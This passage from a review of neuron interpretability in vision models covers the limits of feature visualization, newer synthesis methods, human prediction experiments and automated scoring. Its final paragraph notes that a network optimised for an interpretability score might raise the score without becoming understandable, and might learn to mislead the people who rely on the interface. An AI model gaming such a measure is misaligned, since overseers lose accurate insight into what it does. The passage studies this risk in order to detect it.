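If $x$ is the brightness of a stroke, the first neuron barely responds to a grey stroke and the second responds almost fully. Both neurons respond least and most to the same inputs, so their synthesised images would be identical. A reader who had only these images and guessed a response of 0.5 to the grey stroke would be wrong by 0.45 for either neuron, and any other guess would be further off for one of them. If the two responses to grey were closer to 0 and 1, the unavoidable error would approach 0.5.

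Even for a purely linear neuron with more than one input, a synthesised image shows which pixels raise the response but not how much each one matters. Suppose one neuron computes $0.9a + 0.1b$ from two pixels and another computes $0.1a + 0.9b$. Both give their highest output when the pixels are white and their lowest when they are black, so their synthesised images are the same. If only $a$ is white, though, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

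Geirhos and colleagues examined several kinds of function that a neuron might compute. Among these, synthesised images let a user predict the neuron's response to a new input exactly only if the function is constant or is a linear function of a single input. If the user knows that the function changes slowly enough, they can at least tell whether the response is closer to its minimum or maximum.

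These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for every possible image, but trained neurons may behave more predictably on photographs. The results also concern only the extreme points, so they don't directly apply to feature maps read on many natural images, which show many responses between those extremes.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should either move away from maximisation or build much more structure into the networks themselves. This favours networks that are interpretable by design, but recognisable neurons don't provide the structure that the theorems require. A neuron that a user has approved in Pan and Zhang's network still computes a piecewise linear function, so its extremes alone guarantee nothing about its other values.

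### Newer methods

Recent methods no longer aim for the highest possible response. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) start from real image patches that excite the neuron, then optimise a new image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those of the patches. This discourages endless repetition like the stripes in the example above, because real patches seldom contain it. To keep out irrelevant background, they weight each activation by how much it contributes to the neuron. They report that people found the images easier to understand than those from earlier methods. However, the method depends on photographs again, so the weighting must remove patterns that only accompany what excites the neuron.

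Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose showing how a neuron or sparse feature would change the mix of natural images. If $p(x)$ is how common an image is, they draw samples from

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where β sets the strength of the effect and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that, of all distributions with the same average response, this one stays closest to natural images. Suppose 90 per cent of images give a response of 0, 9 per cent give 1 and 1 per cent give 2. With β = 1.5, the shares become 60, 27 and 13 per cent. Strong responses become much more common, but weaker ones remain.

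In principle, this avoids the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved, because someone who knew $p$ and $q$ completely could calculate $s(x)$ for every natural image, up to a constant and a scale factor. In practice, a person sees only a handful of samples. These come from a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture, so it is again uncertain what the generator contributed. Zhou and colleagues report good results on DINOv3, a recent image encoder, but they define interpretability as closeness to natural images, and images can look natural without sharing a pattern that a person can recognise.

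### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

An explanation should help people predict what a neuron will do. Barez and colleagues define its utility as the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) had already measured this for neurons in Inception-V1. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly excited a neuron and one that gave it a very low value, and had to pick the one that excited it. As a guide, they saw up to nine example images with high responses and nine with low ones. The examples were either synthesised or natural.

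In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 92 per cent with natural photographs. Without examples, they were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. So synthesised images clearly helped, but people were more accurate with natural photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed this. Experts did no better than lay people, and hand-picked neurons were not significantly easier than random ones.

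The natural examples may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to understand how neurons respond to natural images. However, the test doesn't show whether people had identified what caused the neuron to respond. Someone could choose correctly by matching dogs with dogs, even if the neuron responded only to the grass behind them.

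In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a neuron to respond, which is where such images should have their greatest advantage. They took a photograph that excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. One square left the response as high as possible, and the other reduced it as much as possible. People had to pick the copy with the higher response. The experiment recruited 323 crowd workers, and two of the researchers also took the test.

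| Test | No examples | Synthesised examples | Natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak photograph, 10 people | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Same test, 23 people | Not reported here | 72% | 91% |
| Same test, 23 people, one example only | Not reported here | 64% | 73% |
| Covered photographs, crowd workers | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

For the covered photographs, the utility of synthesised images was only about seven percentage points, no higher than that of natural images. Choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area was right 63 per cent of the time. The researchers, who knew the task well, did only slightly better than the crowd workers. The squares were all the same size and couldn't isolate a small pattern, which probably limited everyone's score. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the claim that synthesised images give people a special understanding of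 what causes a neuron to respond.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that neurons in larger networks were no easier to understand, even though larger networks have more neurons to divide patterns among. The study compared nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million weights, trained on about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons, though only 76,000 answers passed all the quality checks. With natural examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

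Synthesised images were again less helpful than natural ones. They worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks than for an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the earlier finding that such training makes neurons easier to interpret.

The accuracy of 80 per cent depends on using the most extreme photographs as test images. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by taking test images from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's responses. Accuracy then fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthesised ones. People had learned to recognise what excites a neuron most, but could predict little about its responses to other images. The theorems about extreme points allow this kind of failure, which also affected the natural examples because they too were chosen from the extremes.

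In the same data, the researchers found no reliable link between how well people understood a neuron and how sparse its activations were, or how clearly its feature map had a single peak. To make neurons readable, Pan and Zhang's loss rewards sparsity, and the loss for interpretable filters rewards a single peak. The finding comes from ordinary networks, so these losses might still help during training, but it is a reason to test whether people understand the resulting neurons.

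### Scoring neurons without people

Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each test image, the program calculates the average similarity to the neuron's strong examples minus the average similarity to its weak examples. If this difference is $\Delta_+$ for the strong test image and $\Delta_-$ for the weak one, the probability of a correct choice is

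$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{0.16}\right),$$

where σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. (The paper prints a multiplication by 0.16, but that could never give a score above about 0.65, and it reports scores of 0.99.) The neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test images. For example, if the strong test image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets and the weak one has 0.3 and 0.4, the differences are 0.3 and −0.1, and $p$ is 0.92.

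The score predicts human accuracy well. For single neurons, the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to choose new neurons that it predicted would be very easy or very hard for people, and tests with 236 people confirmed the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation between −0.5 and −0.6). In one ResNet-50, the average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple patterns, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones. If so, the trade-off may matter less for digits, where simple patterns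 are enough. Wider layers tended to score higher, but sparse autoencoders did not score systematically higher than the original neurons.

A high score means that the images that excite a neuron look alike, but the neuron may still not respond to one recognisable pattern. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its random filters respond strongly to certain colours. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could also score well if the images that excite it only weakly looked like neither. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) addresses this by measuring separately how clearly a neuron's examples share a theme and whether they have several distinct meanings. It compares these measures with people's judgements.

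Automated scoring for language models usually begins with a written description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one model describes what activates a feature, a model then uses that description to predict the feature's activations, and the results are combined across many features. These scores can be too high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in public test data that could inflate the scores. Tang and colleagues used language models in a similar way for image neurons, so their scores need the same scrutiny.

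Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope to turn their score into a term that training can optimise directly. This term would depend on how patterns look to people, which Pan and Zhang's loss does not. But a network trained on the score could learn to raise it without becoming easier to understand, for instance by making each neuron's strongest responses look alike while its weaker responses remain mixed. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues warned in 2018 that optimising a network to look right in an interface might train it to mislead the people using the interface. Testing the neurons on images that produce weaker responses, with people who played no part in the training, would help to detect this problem.
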